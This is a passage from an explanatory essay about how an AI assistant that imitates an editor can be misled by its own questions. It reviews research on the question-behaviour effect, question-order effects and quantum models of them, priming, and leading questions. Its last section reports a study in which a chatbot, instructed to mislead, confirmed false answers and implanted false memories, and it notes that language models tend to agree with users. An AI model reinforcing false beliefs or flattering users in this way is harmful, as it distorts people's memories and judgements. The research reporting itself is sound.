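| The same, corrected for missing studies | 116 tests plus 18 estimated ones | 0.15 | 57% |
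| Wilding and colleagues | 96 studies of health behaviour | 0.14 | 56% |
| Rodrigues and colleagues | 33 randomised comparisons, health behaviour | 0.09 | 54% |
| Miles and colleagues | 43 randomised comparisons, health behaviour | 0.06 | 53% |
| The same, preregistered trials only | 6 trials | −0.02 | 49% |

The three health reviews are *Can answering questions change health behaviours?* (Wilding, Conner and colleagues), *The question–behavior effect* (Rodrigues, O'Brien and French, 2015), and *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020), which updates the 2015 review.

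The estimates differ partly because the reviewers combined different kinds of study. Two thirds of the tests in Wood and colleagues' review used students, and more than a third took place in a laboratory, where researchers nearly always measured the behaviour straight after the question. The average effect was 0.38 in the laboratory and 0.17 outside it. The health reviews by Rodrigues and colleagues and by Miles and colleagues include only randomised trials, many of which involved ordinary adults and outcomes measured months later.

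Publication bias also inflates the averages. Journals are more likely to publish a study that finds an effect, so small studies that found nothing tend to go unpublished. Wood and colleagues found a surplus of small studies with large effects, the usual sign of this bias, and estimated that adding the missing studies would reduce the average to 0.15. Miles and colleagues also found signs of it.

Preregistration guards against publication bias, because researchers publish their plan before they have results, which makes a disappointing result harder to leave unpublished. The six preregistered trials in Miles and colleagues' review, with about 59,000 people, showed no effect on average, while the other 37 studies showed an average effect of 0.09. But the studies with the soundest methods still showed a small effect of 0.07, and Wilding and colleagues found the same effect in the best studies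 in their review. Miles and colleagues conclude that the effect is probably real but small and inconsistent, and that publication bias could still account for it.

Two thirds of the people in the preregistered trials came from one Scottish trial of bowel-cancer screening. Its protocol, *Anticipated regret to increase uptake of colorectal cancer screening in Scotland (ARTICS)*, describes three groups: one received no questionnaire, one received general questions about health, and one received the same questions plus two about whether they would regret not being screened. Such trials normally count everyone who was sent a questionnaire, including those who did not answer. If only half of them answer, an effect on those who do will look half as large. The effect on a demonstrator who answers an imitator's questions could therefore be larger than these trials report.

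Godin, Bélanger-Gravel and colleagues (2011), in *The effect of mere-measurement of cognitions on physical activity behavior*, argue that people seem to need to complete the questionnaire for the effect to occur. But people who complete questionnaires may also be more likely to go to screenings, so comparing them with everyone else would exaggerate the effect. Across 72 tests outside the laboratory, Wood and colleagues found no clear sign that the effect was larger when response rates were higher.

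The results behind these averages also varied a lot. In Miles and colleagues' review, chance would explain only about half of the spread in the studies' results, and the six preregistered trials were even less consistent. An average near zero therefore doesn't rule out an effect in some studies.

### Why might a question change what people do?

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, and the choice between them matters for an imitator because they predict different changes in the demonstrator.

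One proposal is that the question brings a person's attitude to mind, which makes her more likely to act on it. An editor who likes encouraging new writers would then do so more after being asked about it, and one who finds new writers tiresome would do so less. In some experiments, people retrieved their attitudes faster after such a question, but other experiments showed no difference. The proposal also doesn't easily account for effects that researchers have observed up to a year later, when the attitude should no longer be fresh in mind. Wood and colleagues found that effects were slightly larger in studies where more people had answered and were likely to favour the behaviour. This pattern accounted for less than 0.1% of the variation between studies and disappeared once they took other differences into account.

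Another proposed explanation is that people feel pressure to be consistent. Someone who says she will answer every author within a week may remember that she often hasn't, feel uncomfortable, and start replying sooner. The discomfort would move her towards what she thinks she ought to do, even if she doesn't enjoy it. Across studies, however, the effect of asking was no larger where failing to act would have caused more discomfort.

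A question may also lead someone to imagine doing something and mistake the ease of imagining it for a sign that she will do it. Levav and Fitzsimons, in *When Questions Change Behavior*, found larger effects in three experiments when the behaviour was easier to imagine. Wood and colleagues found the opposite across studies. In a related account, answering the question gives a person practice at the decision, which makes it easier the next time. If so, the effect should be larger when the question closely matches the later behaviour. One set of experiments on shopping found this, but the wider review did not.

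These were weak tests, because the reviewers had to estimate for themselves how uncomfortable or easy to imagine each behaviour would be for the participants. *A meta-analytic synthesis of the question-behavior effect*, by Spangenberg, Kareklas and colleagues, combined 104 studies and found some support for each of four families of explanation. Several mechanisms may operate at once, or different ones may operate in different situations.

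People may also fail to resist a question's influence because it does not look like persuasion. Williams, Fitzsimons and Block (2004), in *When Consumers Do Not Recognize “Benign” Intention Questions as Persuasion Attempts*, found that people who saw a question as an attempt to influence them corrected for it if they had enough attention to spare. This may explain why a university's fundraising campaign gained nothing by first asking graduates whether they would give. With or without the question, 46% pledged money. The graduates could easily guess its purpose because the caller came from the university. An assistant that asks questions to learn has no obvious motive to persuade, so the editor may be less guarded.

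### When is the effect larger?

Wood and colleagues examined more than twenty features of the studies. When they analysed the promising ones together, three were still linked to a larger effect: behaviour that other people approve of, behaviour that is very easy, and student participants. The effect averaged 0.31 in tests with students and 0.12 in tests with other people. But these features explained less than 1% of the variation between studies, so they are of little use for predicting how a particular person will react.

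Most of the evidence concerns behaviours that researchers want to encourage. The 2025 review *The mere-measurement effect of patient-reported outcomes* found only nine suitable articles on medical questionnaires, and seven were about getting more people to attend check-ups or treatment.

For risky or disapproved behaviour, the evidence conflicts. Wood and colleagues' average effect over 18 tests was −0.05, a slight and uncertain decrease, but the results varied widely. *License to Sin* (Fitzsimons, Nunes and Williams, 2007) found that questions increased habits that people condemn but also enjoy. Students who were asked on the first day of a course whether they would skip classes missed 3.8 on average, compared with 3.0 for the others. Wilding and colleagues found that questions slightly reduced some health risks. Asking the editor about a bad habit could therefore make it either more or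 less frequent.

### Repeated surveys

Most of these experiments involved one or two questions, asked once. An assistant that learns from the editor for months is more like a panel survey, which returns to the same people repeatedly. Survey researchers use the term "panel conditioning" for changes in people's answers or behaviour caused by taking part in earlier rounds.

*Being Surveyed Can Change Later Behavior and Related Parameter Estimates* (Zwane et al., 2011) reports five field experiments in developing countries that tested whether being surveyed changes people's behaviour. The researchers randomly chose whom to survey about health or household finances, then measured the use of a related product without relying on what people said. Surveys increased the use of water treatment products and the purchase of medical insurance in the three health experiments, but had no detectable effect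 on borrowing in the two experiments on small loans. One explanation is that a survey draws attention to something people had been neglecting, which would matter more for untreated water than for a loan they had already considered.

Frequent surveys about diarrhoea also distorted Zwane and colleagues' estimate of how much cleaner source water helps. If questions lead families to treat their water at home, a cleaner source helps them less. An imitator's designers could make a similar mistake if they tested a new feature for handling late authors while also questioning the editor about late authors. They might credit the feature with a change that the questions had caused.

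More questioning does not necessarily have more effect. Rodrigues and colleagues did not find that more intensive questioning changed behaviour more, and Wood and colleagues found no link between the number of questions and the size of the effect. But we can't infer much from either result about an assistant that asks hundreds of questions, since Wood and colleagues' studies typically asked just one, about the person's plans. Barber and colleagues came closer to that situation. They interviewed young American women about pregnancy and contraception every week for a year, and compared them with women interviewed only at the start and the end. Their trial had fewer than 200 women, though, so it could detect only a large effect. Miles and colleagues averaged the results of studies of sexual behaviour, including this one, and found no clear change.

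### What should an imitator expect when it asks "would you do X?"

Suppose the assistant asks the editor whether she would write an encouraging note to an author whose book she had rejected. She currently does this half the time. She says yes, as most people would, because it sounds kind.

The assistant's biggest mistake would be to believe her answer. Her past mail is a better guide to how often she writes such notes. In the health club experiment, 61% of members said they would go within the week, but only 14% went. People overstate how often they do admirable things whether or not the question changes them, and an imitator that learns from their answers will copy the overstatement. DAgger can make the same error when its demonstrator describes what she would do instead of doing it.

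The question's effect on her behaviour is likely to be much smaller. If she responded like the average person in Miles and colleagues' review, she would write the note 53% of the time instead of 50%. Using Wood and colleagues' uncorrected average, it would be 61%, but that figure relies heavily on studies of students and laboratory experiments. A three-point shift would add little to the errors that digital twins already make, and detecting it in one person's mail would require a very large number of messages.

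However, an average over thousands of people is a poor guide to how a question will affect one editor. In Nickerson and Rogers's trial, the planning questions had a sizeable effect on people who were the only voter in their household and no clear effect on the rest. The questions seem to have changed people who had not yet worked out what they would do, and an imitator that asks about what it is least sure of may often ask the editor about things she has not worked out either. The wording matters too. "Do you write to authors you have turned down?" is like the question that had little effect on turnout. "When will you write to the three you turned down this week, and what will you do first?" is more like the planning questions, and could well lead her to write to them.

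## Does the order of the questions change the answers?

In September 1997 the polling company Gallup asked 1,002 Americans whether they generally thought President Bill Clinton was honest and trustworthy, and whether they thought the same of Vice President Al Gore. Half were asked about Clinton first, and half about Gore first. On the first question, 50% of those asked about Clinton trusted him, and 68% of those asked about Gore trusted him. On the second question, the figures were 57% for Clinton and 60% for Gore, so the gap between the two men was 3 points instead of 18.

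Order effects like this one matter to any imitator that asks more than one question, because they change the next answer the imitator learns from. The question-behaviour effect, by contrast, concerns what people do later.

### Four patterns

*A Quantum Question Order Model Supported by Empirical Tests* (Wang and Busemeyer, 2013) reanalysed this poll and three others that the survey researcher David Moore had collected as examples of different order effects. The percentages below exclude people who gave neither answer, so the Clinton and Gore figures differ slightly from those above.

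| Pattern | Statement | Agreed when it came first | Agreed when it came second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency (the two ratings move closer) | Clinton is honest | 53% | 59% |
| | Gore is honest | 76% | 67% |
| Contrast (they move apart) | Newt Gingrich is honest | 48% | 41% |
| | Bob Dole is honest | 69% | 71% |
| Additive (both rise) | Many or almost all white people dislike black people | 42% | 54% |
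| | Many or almost all black people dislike white people | 46% | 56% |
| Subtractive (both fall) | Pete Rose should be eligible for baseball's Hall of Fame | 66% | 54% |
| | Joe Jackson should be eligible | 48% | 36% |

Moore chose these polls because they showed order effects, so they are a poor guide to how large such effects usually are.

Psychologists have several ordinary explanations for these order effects. Moore thought that people saw Clinton and Gore as similar, so an opinion of one carried over to the other. With Gingrich and Dole, two Republican leaders, people may instead have judged the second man against the first. A question about hostility in one group may bring hostility in general to mind, which would raise the figures for both groups.

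An earlier question can also make a topic more prominent. *Evolutionary Processes in Quantum Decision Theory* cites a December 2008 poll in which 78% of Americans said they were dissatisfied with the way things were going in the country, compared with 88% of people who had just answered a question about how George W. Bush was doing as president.

Other explanations involve the rules of ordinary conversation. Americans were more willing to let Russian reporters into the United States if they had first said whether Russia should let American reporters in, presumably because a different answer would have looked unfair. People also avoid repeating themselves, so someone who has just described her town's economy may take a question about the state's economy to be about the rest of the state. *Contrast effects and subtraction in part-whole questions* describes telephone interviews with 913 adults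 in Oregon and 786 in Idaho, whose answers about their state's economy changed when a question about the local economy came first.

In that last case, her opinion of the economy may be the same in both orders, and only her reading of the question has changed. In other cases, the earlier question may have changed what she thinks, at least for a moment. The polls cannot distinguish these possibilities because they recorded one answer straight after another and did not follow up with people later.

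### A model in which a question moves the person

Wang and Busemeyer propose a mathematical model of all four patterns. The model uses the probability rules of quantum mechanics, but they do not claim that quantum physics explains what happens in the brain. Its central idea is that answering a question changes a person's state of mind, and she answers the next question from that changed state. Two questions commute if asking them in either order gives the same probabilities for the answers, and the model allows for questions that do not commute.

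The simplest version fits on a sheet of paper. An arrow of length 1 represents the person's beliefs. One pair of perpendicular lines represents "yes" and "no" to the question about Clinton, and another pair, at an angle to the first, represents "yes" and "no" to the question about Gore. The model then works as follows:

1. Find the angle between the arrow and the line for an answer. The probability of that answer is the square of the angle's cosine.
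2. Once the person has answered, turn the arrow so that it lies along the line for the answer she gave.
3. Use the new position of the arrow to find the probabilities for the next question.

In Wang and Busemeyer's illustration, the two "yes" lines are 45 degrees apart and the arrow lies between them, about 33 degrees from Clinton's and 12 degrees from Gore's. If the first question is about Clinton, the probability of a "yes" is cos²(33°), or about 0.70. If it is about Gore, the probability is cos²(12°), or about 0.96. Either answer to the first question moves the arrow to 45 degrees from both the "yes" and "no" lines for the other man, so the probability of a "yes" to the second question is 0.50. The gap between the two men therefore disappears when each comes second, whereas in the poll it only narrowed.

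Ordinary probability theory doesn't produce order effects by itself, because "yes to A and yes to B" is the same event as "yes to B and yes to A". A modeller can make the probabilities depend on the order, but this allows any order effect, so it doesn't predict what the effect will look like.

The quantum model also would not let an imitator predict how a new pair of questions will affect the editor. In the model, whether a pair shows consistency, contrast or another pattern depends on an index of how similar the two "yes" answers are, and researchers normally estimate that index from the poll they are trying to explain.

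### The QQ equality

The model does make one exact prediction without estimating anything. Wang and Busemeyer call it the QQ equality, short for "quantum question". In the notation below, the question on the left of each pair came first:

p(A yes, B yes) + p(A no, B no) = p(B yes, A yes) + p(B no, A no)

The probability of giving the same answer to both questions does not depend on their order, even if the probability of each answer does.

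The drawing on paper shows why. Let d be the angle between the two "yes" lines. After a "yes" to A, the arrow lies on A's "yes" line, so the probability of a "yes" to B is cos²d. After a "no" to A, the arrow lies on A's "no" line, which is also at an angle d to B's "no" line, so the probability of a "no" to B is also cos²d. Swapping the questions doesn't change the angle, so the person gives the same answer to both with probability cos²d in either order.

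The result also holds when the arrow lives in a space with many dimensions and "yes" covers a whole region of it. Let P be the operation that keeps only the part of the arrow in the region for "yes" to A, so that 1 − P keeps the part for "no". Let Q do the same for B. The probability of two "yes" answers, with A first, is the squared length of what remains of the arrow after P and then Q, which depends on the product PQP. The probability of two "no" answers depends in the same way on (1 − P)(1 − Q)(1 − P). Applying P twice has the same effect as applying it once, so multiplying out and adding gives

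PQP + (1 − P)(1 − Q)(1 − P) = 1 − P − Q + PQ + QP

Swapping P and Q does not change the right-hand side, so the total is the same in both orders. The separate terms PQP and QPQ can differ, which is how the model allows order effects.

The prediction is almost exactly right for Clinton and Gore. When Clinton came first, 49.0% said "yes" to both questions and 28.9% said "no" to both, a total of 77.9%. When Gore came first, the figures were 56.3% and 21.3%, a total of 77.6%. The table gives the corresponding totals for the other polls and for two experiments that Wang and Busemeyer ran with a little over 100 people for each question order.

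| Pair of questions | Same answer to both, one order | Same answer to both, other order |
|---|---|---|
| Clinton and Gore | 77.9% | 77.6% |
| Gingrich and Dole | 59.7% | 59.4% |
| Racial hostility (Gallup) | 82.1% | 80.2% |
| Racial hostility (experiment) | 64.7% | 72.2% |
| Affirmative action for minorities and for women (experiment) | 79.7% | 84.0% |
| Rose and Jackson | 65.8% | 81.0% |

Sampling error limits how much each comparison can show. The Clinton–Gore poll had only about 440 people in each order, so chance alone could easily produce a gap of five points, and the near-perfect match is partly luck. The experiment on racial hostility was so small that its gap of 7.6 points is compatible with either no real difference or a large one.

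Wang, Solloway and colleagues (2014) tested the equality on a larger scale in *Context Effects Produced by Question Orders Reveal Quantum Nature of Human Judgments*, using 70 national surveys, each with between 651 and 3,006 participants, and the two experiments. They report strong support for it. However, many of the surveys covered the same topics. According to the list in *Testing quantum-like models of judgment for question order effect* (Boyer-Kassem, Duchêne and Guerci, 2015), 26 of them paired approval of the president with satisfaction about the country, and another 15 asked about Republican and Democratic leaders in Congress. A later review, *Non-commutative structures of brain and cognition*, concludes that the equality also holds in tasks involving perception and memory.

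### When something comes between the questions

The poll about Rose and Jackson clearly broke the equality, with a gap of 15 points. Gallup did not expect people to know enough about the two baseball players, so before each question it explained why the player was ineligible. Rose faced charges of gambling on games, and Jackson of taking gamblers' money to fix the 1919 World Series, so people heard new information between their two answers. Wang and Busemeyer argue that the equality should fail here because it assumes that only the answer to the previous question has changed the person's state.

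This explanation is reasonable, but they offered it after the poll's results were public. *Beyond-Quantum Modeling of Question Order Effects and Response Replicability in Psychological Measurements* (2015) argues that if the explanation about each player counts as part of the question about him, then Gallup asked two longer questions in both orders, and the equality should have held at least approximately. A clean test would ask people the same pair of questions with and without information in between.

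Language-model interviewers often add a summary or an explanation before the next question. The share of matching answers may then depend on the order too, which matters for an imitator on either view.

### Does the equality show that the model is right?

The flat drawing explains the equality well but doesn't describe real polls accurately. If it did, people would repeat their first answer equally often, whether that answer was "yes" or "no" and whichever question came first. In the Clinton–Gore poll, 92% of those who said "yes" to Clinton also said "yes" to Gore, but only 62% of those who said "no" to Clinton also said "no" to Gore. When the Gore question came first, 74% of those who said "yes" repeated their answer, compared with 89% of those who said "no".

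Boyer-Kassem and colleagues show that this requirement holds for every "non-degenerate" model, meaning one that represents each answer by a single line, as in the drawing. They tested the requirement on all 72 data sets. The answers clearly violated it in 65 of them. The other seven showed no detectable order effect, so explaining them does not require a quantum model.

This result does not rule out "degenerate" models, in which an answer covers a plane or a larger region. People can have different reasons for saying "yes" when asked if Clinton is honest, and a larger region can represent those different states of mind. Wang and Busemeyer had already allowed for such models and used the drawing only as an illustration. But Boyer-Kassem and colleagues warn that adding dimensions until a model fits would explain little. They ask researchers to say what the extra dimensions stand for and to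 derive further predictions that could turn out wrong. Such tests are needed because the equality fixes only one of the six independent percentages that a pair of questions produces across the two orders.

A harder problem is that models without quantum mathematics can make the same prediction. *Classic-Probability Accounts Of Mirrored (Quantum-Like) Order Effects In Human Judgments*, by Kellen, Singmann and Batchelder, describes a class of "repeat-choice" models that predict the equality and fit the survey data about as well as the quantum model.

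Repetition can leave the total share of matching answers the same in both orders. Suppose one person in three repeats her first answer when asked the second question, whatever her views, and everyone else answers both questions from opinions they already hold. The repeaters' answers always match, and the others' match whenever their two opinions agree, which does not depend on the order. This model also produces a consistency effect. Starting from the percentages that Clinton and Gore received when each came first, it predicts 61% for Clinton and 69% for Gore when each comes second. The actual figures were 59% and 67%.

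Kellen and colleagues also object to pooling everyone's answers. Survey respondents differ, and treating them as alike can make a correct classical model look wrong. Some of the classical models that Wang, Solloway and colleagues rejected may have failed for this reason.

Researchers who favour quantum mathematics have derived the equality in a similar way. *Incorporating episodic memory into quantum models of judgement and decision* (Busemeyer, Ozawa and colleagues, 2025) describes a model by Ozawa and Khrennikov in which everyone starts with a definite opinion on both questions. After giving their first answer, some people keep both opinions, a second group changes the opinion they have not yet given to match that answer, and a third group changes it to differ. The second group always gives matching answers and the third never does, so the order again has no effect on the total number of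 people whose answers match. The order can still change individual answers. A person in the second group who starts with "no" on A and "yes" on B says "no" twice if A comes first and "yes" twice if B does.

These accounts disagree about whether a person has an opinion on both questions before anyone asks. In Ozawa and Khrennikov's model she does, and Busemeyer and colleagues note that researchers could use the model to estimate those opinions. In the models that follow Wang and Busemeyer, she has no such pair of opinions. An imitator could still learn how the editor would answer either question if it came first, but it could not recover an earlier pair of answers because there would be none. The polls described here do not show which account is right.

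### Asking the same question again

A developer might check whether a question has changed the editor by asking her an earlier question again. In the quantum model, if she answers A, then B, then A again, her second answer to A can differ from her first because B has moved the arrow. *Quantum Models for Psychological Measurements* (Khrennikov, Basieva, Busemeyer and colleagues, 2014) points out that people often repeat their earlier answer, and that the standard quantum model cannot combine such reliable repetition with order effects.

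Busemeyer and Wang (2017), in *Is there a problem with quantum models of psychological measurements?*, ran the experiment with 325 people and 12 sets of issues. Some people changed their answers to the repeated question. The result is still controversial because the researchers had told participants to reconsider, which may have encouraged them to change their answers.

Busemeyer and colleagues' newer models add a memory of earlier answers. In two of them, a person can remember agreeing with a statement and repeat that answer even though they are no longer sure of it. If the editor does this, the assistant will record a stable opinion when she has begun to doubt it. For the same reason, the consistency scores used to normalise a digital twin's accuracy may be too high if the two rounds are close together.

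### Order effects in training labels

The same problem arises when developers pay people to label training examples for an AI system, for instance by marking which social media posts are offensive. Each annotator usually labels a long series of examples. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) found in *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks* that annotators' judgements changed with the order in which they saw the examples.

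The order of information can matter too. The Psychonomic Society's *Disentangling our inner Schrödinger* describes an experiment by Yearsley and Trueblood in which people judged the chances of candidates in the 2016 US presidential race. Participants thought a candidate was more likely to win the nomination if they heard about the candidate's defeat and then a victory than if they heard about the victory first.

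Collecting more labels doesn't necessarily help. If ten annotators all see a mild insult just after a violent threat, most may mark the insult as harmless, and a developer could mistake their agreement for accuracy. A model trained on those labels would learn how people judge the insult after a threat, which may differ from how they judge it on its own.

### Why an adaptive questioner is more exposed

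Pollsters usually decide the order of their questions in advance. If everyone answers in the same order, comparisons between people remain fairly sound as long as the earlier questions influence everyone similarly. If pollsters randomize the order, they can measure its effect. An adaptive questioner does neither, because it chooses each question based on what the person has just said.

Suppose an interviewer uses people's answers to an opening question to decide whether to ask about Clinton or Gore first. Two groups with identical views of both men could then be asked about them in opposite orders. Going by the Gallup figures, their trust in Clinton would appear to differ by 7 points and their trust in Gore by 8. The interviewer would record this as a difference between the groups, and a digital twin trained on the answers would reproduce it.

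The effect of a question on later answers may also depend on how the person answered it, which survey researchers call a conditional order effect. An editor who has just said she is strict about deadlines may feel bound to refuse the next request for more time, while one who has said she is flexible may feel bound to grant it. An adaptive assistant would add to this effect by asking the two editors different follow-up questions. Smith (1982), in *Conditional Order Effects*, described question order as probably the least developed part of survey research, even after more than forty years of study.

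Order effects also distort the calculation of expected information gain. In the earlier example, a "yes" to the question about a second extension left the assistant 90% sure that its editor was lenient. Suppose the assistant then asks a closely related question that would be just as informative if it came first, and she says "yes" again. If the assistant treats the two answers as separate evidence, it becomes 98.8% sure that she is lenient. But if she repeats her previous answer one time in three regardless of her views, the correct figure is 95.5%, so the assistant's chance of being wrong is nearly four times what it calculates.

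Wang and Busemeyer expect order effects mainly with new or unusual combinations of questions, where people have to work out an answer on the spot. Someone with long experience of the subjects of both questions can form a settled view that covers them together. An imitator that seeks out uncertain cases will ask many unfamiliar questions, often several related ones in a row.

Asking each question in isolation would not fully solve the problem, because order also affects the editor's ordinary work. She may be more generous to a late author after reading another author's apology, and a good imitator should copy that if it reads the same mail. Problems arise when the assistant learns from answers that follow its own questions and then has to act on messages that arrive in a different order.

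With a thousand respondents, Gallup could try both orders on different people, but the editor's assistant has only one demonstrator. If it asks her about strictness and then about exceptions, it can't find out how she would have answered if it had asked about exceptions first. It could ask again in the opposite order a month later, but she might remember her earlier answers or have changed her mind for other reasons.

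## Can a probe create the response it is meant to reveal?

An order effect needs two questions, but a single probe can affect its own answer. Every probe gives the person some material, such as a word, a description of an event, a price or a set of options. If some of it reappears in her answer, the imitator may mistake it for information about her. The evidence that this happens is weak when the probe supplies only a stray word, and much stronger when it supplies a false fact or a starting point for an opinion she has not yet formed.

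### Priming words and priming behaviour

Psychologists first studied priming with single words. In a standard test, people see a string of letters and decide as quickly as they can whether it is a word. They recognise "nurse" faster after "doctor" than after "airplane", as *On the psychology of environmental preferences* explains. The difference is typically a few hundredths of a second. The usual explanation is that memory links related concepts, so thinking of one makes the others easier to bring to mind.

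Social psychologists later made the bolder claim that incidental words or thoughts can change complex behaviour without the person noticing. One team reported that people answered more general-knowledge questions correctly after thinking about professors than after thinking about soccer hooligans. *Priming Intelligent Behavior* tested that claim and called the effect "an elusive phenomenon".

The most famous study of this kind is by Bargh, Chen and Burrows (1996). Participants rearranged scrambled words into sentences, and some were given several words related to old age. An assistant with a stopwatch then timed them as they walked down the corridor to leave. Those who had seen the old-age words walked more slowly, and almost none of them had noticed a connection. The two walking experiments had only 30 participants each, according to FORRT's *Replications & Reversals*, a catalogue of attempts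 to repeat well-known findings. The catalogue now lists the effect as "reversed".

In *Behavioral Priming*, Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012) repeated the study with 120 students, using hidden infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch. The experimenters did not know which words each student had seen. Students took 6.27 seconds to walk the corridor after the old-age words and 6.39 seconds after neutral ones, so there was no sign of the effect.

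They then ran a second experiment with 50 students and ten experimenters. They led half the experimenters to expect that the old-age words would make people walk more slowly, and the other half to expect the opposite. This time the experimenters knew which words each student had seen, and they used a stopwatch as well as the sensors.

| Experimenter expected | Words shown | Sensors | Stopwatch |
|---|---|---|---|
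| Slower walking | Old age | 6.95 s | 7.25 s |
| Slower walking | Neutral | 6.52 s | 6.73 s |
| Faster walking | Old age | 6.07 s | 5.80 s |
| Faster walking | Neutral | 6.01 s | 6.43 s |

According to the sensors, the old-age words slowed people down only when the experimenter expected them to. The stopwatch readings were also biased. Experimenters who expected faster walking recorded a speed-up of about 0.6 seconds that the sensors did not show. Each group had only five experimenters, so the exact figures are not very reliable, but the experiment shows how an expectation could affect both a person's behaviour and the record of it.

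The editor's assistant always has an expectation about what she will write, because its job is to predict her. If it shows her its predicted reply and asks "Is this what you would write?", the question reveals that expectation to her.

### Why the reviews of priming disagree

Meta-analyses appear to support behavioural priming. *On Priming Action*, by Weingarten, Chen and colleagues, combined 352 results from 133 studies and found an average effect of about a third of a standard deviation, with little distortion from publication bias. *Priming Behavior*, by Dai, Yang and colleagues (2023), extended the work to 351 studies and also concluded that priming affects behaviour.

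Attempts to repeat individual studies, by contrast, have mostly failed. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) collected 70 close replications of 49 findings. The effect was smaller than the original in 94% of the replications, and only 17% (12 of 70) found a statistically significant effect in the original direction. Twelve of the 18 replications that included an original author succeeded, so none of the 52 independent replications did.

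*Priming* (2026), a critique of Dai and colleagues' review published on the researcher's blog Replication Index, attributes the favourable averages to publication bias. The blog also describes Sotola's reanalysis of the studies that Weingarten and colleagues had combined. From the spread of the published results, Sotola estimated that 12.4% would be significant again if someone repeated the studies exactly. As Replication Index acknowledges, this does not prove that such effects never occur. But the independent replications are the better guide, because they were reported regardless of their results, and they suggest that most of the original effects were absent or too small to detect.

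Priming effects on judgement have also been hard to replicate. In a classic experiment by Srull and Wyer, people who had read hostile material judged an ambiguous character called Donald differently. *Registered Replication Report on Srull* (2018), which describes a repeat of the experiment in many laboratories, concludes that the methods do not produce an effect large enough to detect routinely.

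Sherman and Rivers (2021), in *There's Nothing Social about Social Priming*, argue that some famous failures don't justify dismissing the whole field of priming research, since other priming effects are robust. For an imitator, this means that the word "deadline" in a question is unlikely to make the editor stricter with authors that afternoon. One item is more likely to affect her response to the next, while it is still fresh in her mind.

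### Priming in data collected in sequence

Priming may be one reason annotators' labels depend on the order of the examples. In *Affective Priming Score*, Gutierrez Maestro, Banaee and Loutfi (2025) describe earlier work in which people were more likely to label a neutral face as sad just after seeing several sad faces. They wanted to know whether priming also affects physiological recordings, where nobody chooses a label.

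The researchers used a public dataset in which 15 people watched 15 happy, neutral or sad film clips per session while electrodes recorded their brain activity. For each moment, a program scored whether the signal looked more like those from earlier clips with the same emotion or those from clips with the emotion that had come just before. A high score suggested that the previous emotion was lingering. The researchers then trained models to recognise the emotions, with and without the highest-scoring 9% of the data.

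One type of model, trained on all the data, mistook the current emotion for the previous one 17.3% of the time. Without the high-scoring data, this error rate fell to 8.4%, and overall accuracy rose from 77.5% to 83.7%. A second type of model improved less. On another dataset, with seven emotions and more gradual changes between them, these errors clearly fell in only one of four sessions, and accuracy fell in two.

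The evidence that emotions linger is indirect, because brain recordings made soon after one another can be similar for other reasons, such as tiredness or a slight shift in the electrodes. Whatever the cause, the practical problem for an imitator's designers is that a response recorded just after another stimulus may partly reflect the earlier one.

### Leading questions

A question can also convey information about its subject. Loftus and Palmer (1974), in *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents and asked how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other. For some of the students, the question used "smashed into", "collided", "bumped" or "contacted" instead. The average estimate was 40.8 miles per hour with "smashed into" and 31.8 with "contacted".

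The students' speed estimates depended less on which film they saw than on the verb in the question. Their estimates averaged 37.7 miles per hour for a staged crash at 20, and 36.1 for one at 40. They had little idea of the speed, so the wording could easily influence them.

Loftus and Palmer saw two possible explanations. The word "smashed" might have led a student hesitating between 30 and 40 to choose the higher number without changing what she remembered, or it might have changed the memory itself. To find out, they showed 150 students a film of another accident, then asked a third of them the "smashed" question, a third the "hit" question and the rest nothing about speed. A week later they asked everyone whether they had seen broken glass, although the film showed none. Sixteen of the 50 students in the "smashed" group said yes, compared with seven in the "hit" group and six in the group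 not asked about speed.

The "smashed" group had also given higher speeds, and people who think a crash was fast may expect broken glass. But when Loftus and Palmer compared students who had given similar speeds, the "smashed" group still said they had seen glass more often, by about 12 percentage points on average. The researchers took this as a sign that the question had altered the memory itself.

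The speed result has not held up well. Holmes, Kassin and Flusberg (2024), in *When does suggestive language shape memory for car accidents?*, tested 1,204 people and found no overall difference between "smashed" and either "hit" or "contacted". Several earlier attempts to replicate the result had also failed. The expected effect was more common among people who had written only a short description of the accident, which Holmes and colleagues took as a sign that a weak memory is easier to influence. They found this pattern in both experiments, but it came from an exploratory analysis and needs further testing.

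In *Replication Through a Kaleidoscope*, Zwaan describes plans to repeat the study in about 20 languages. Loftus recalled in an interview with Zwaan that the original participants may have heard breaking glass, though they saw none. That would make the false answers less surprising, but it wouldn't by itself explain why the "smashed" group gave more of them, since all three groups watched the same film.

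The evidence that questions can change what people report is stronger when the question or a later account states something false than when the question only uses a loaded verb. *The misinformation effect* (2026) reports a new version of a 1978 experiment by Loftus and colleagues and finds that false information given after an event reliably distorts what people say they remember. Part of the effect came from participants giving the answer they thought the researchers wanted, so the false detail may have changed those answers without changing the participants' memories.

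### When the interviewer is a chatbot

Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, tested what happens when a language model asks the leading questions. They showed 200 people a silent security-camera video of an armed robbery and randomly divided them into four groups of 50. One group had no interview. The other three answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One of these groups took a written survey, one was questioned by a chatbot that followed a script, and one by a chatbot that also commented on each answer. One misleading question asked whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot.

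The researchers had instructed the commenting chatbot to reinforce false answers. If someone said yes to the camera question, the chatbot told them they were correct and added that the camera had probably recorded the robbers' vehicle. Everyone then rated whether they remembered various details, from 1 (definitely no) to 7 (definitely yes), and again a week later. A rating above 4 for any of the five false details counted as a false memory.

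| Interview | False details remembered straight afterwards | A week later |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Written survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot that confirmed false answers | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The confirming chatbot produced more false memories than the scripted chatbot or the written survey. Those two did not differ clearly from each other, so the chat format may not matter much. These figures show what a chatbot can do when its designers tell it to mislead, but they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary one would. Still, language models sometimes state false things by accident and tend to agree with their users, so a milder version of this effect could occur without anyone intending it.

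People who had no interview also remembered nearly twice as many false details after a week. Chan and colleagues suggest that over time people confuse what they saw with what they imagined or heard later. The first memory test was meant to measure false memories, but it may also have created some, because it asked everyone about the false details, including whether one of the robbers had a tattoo.

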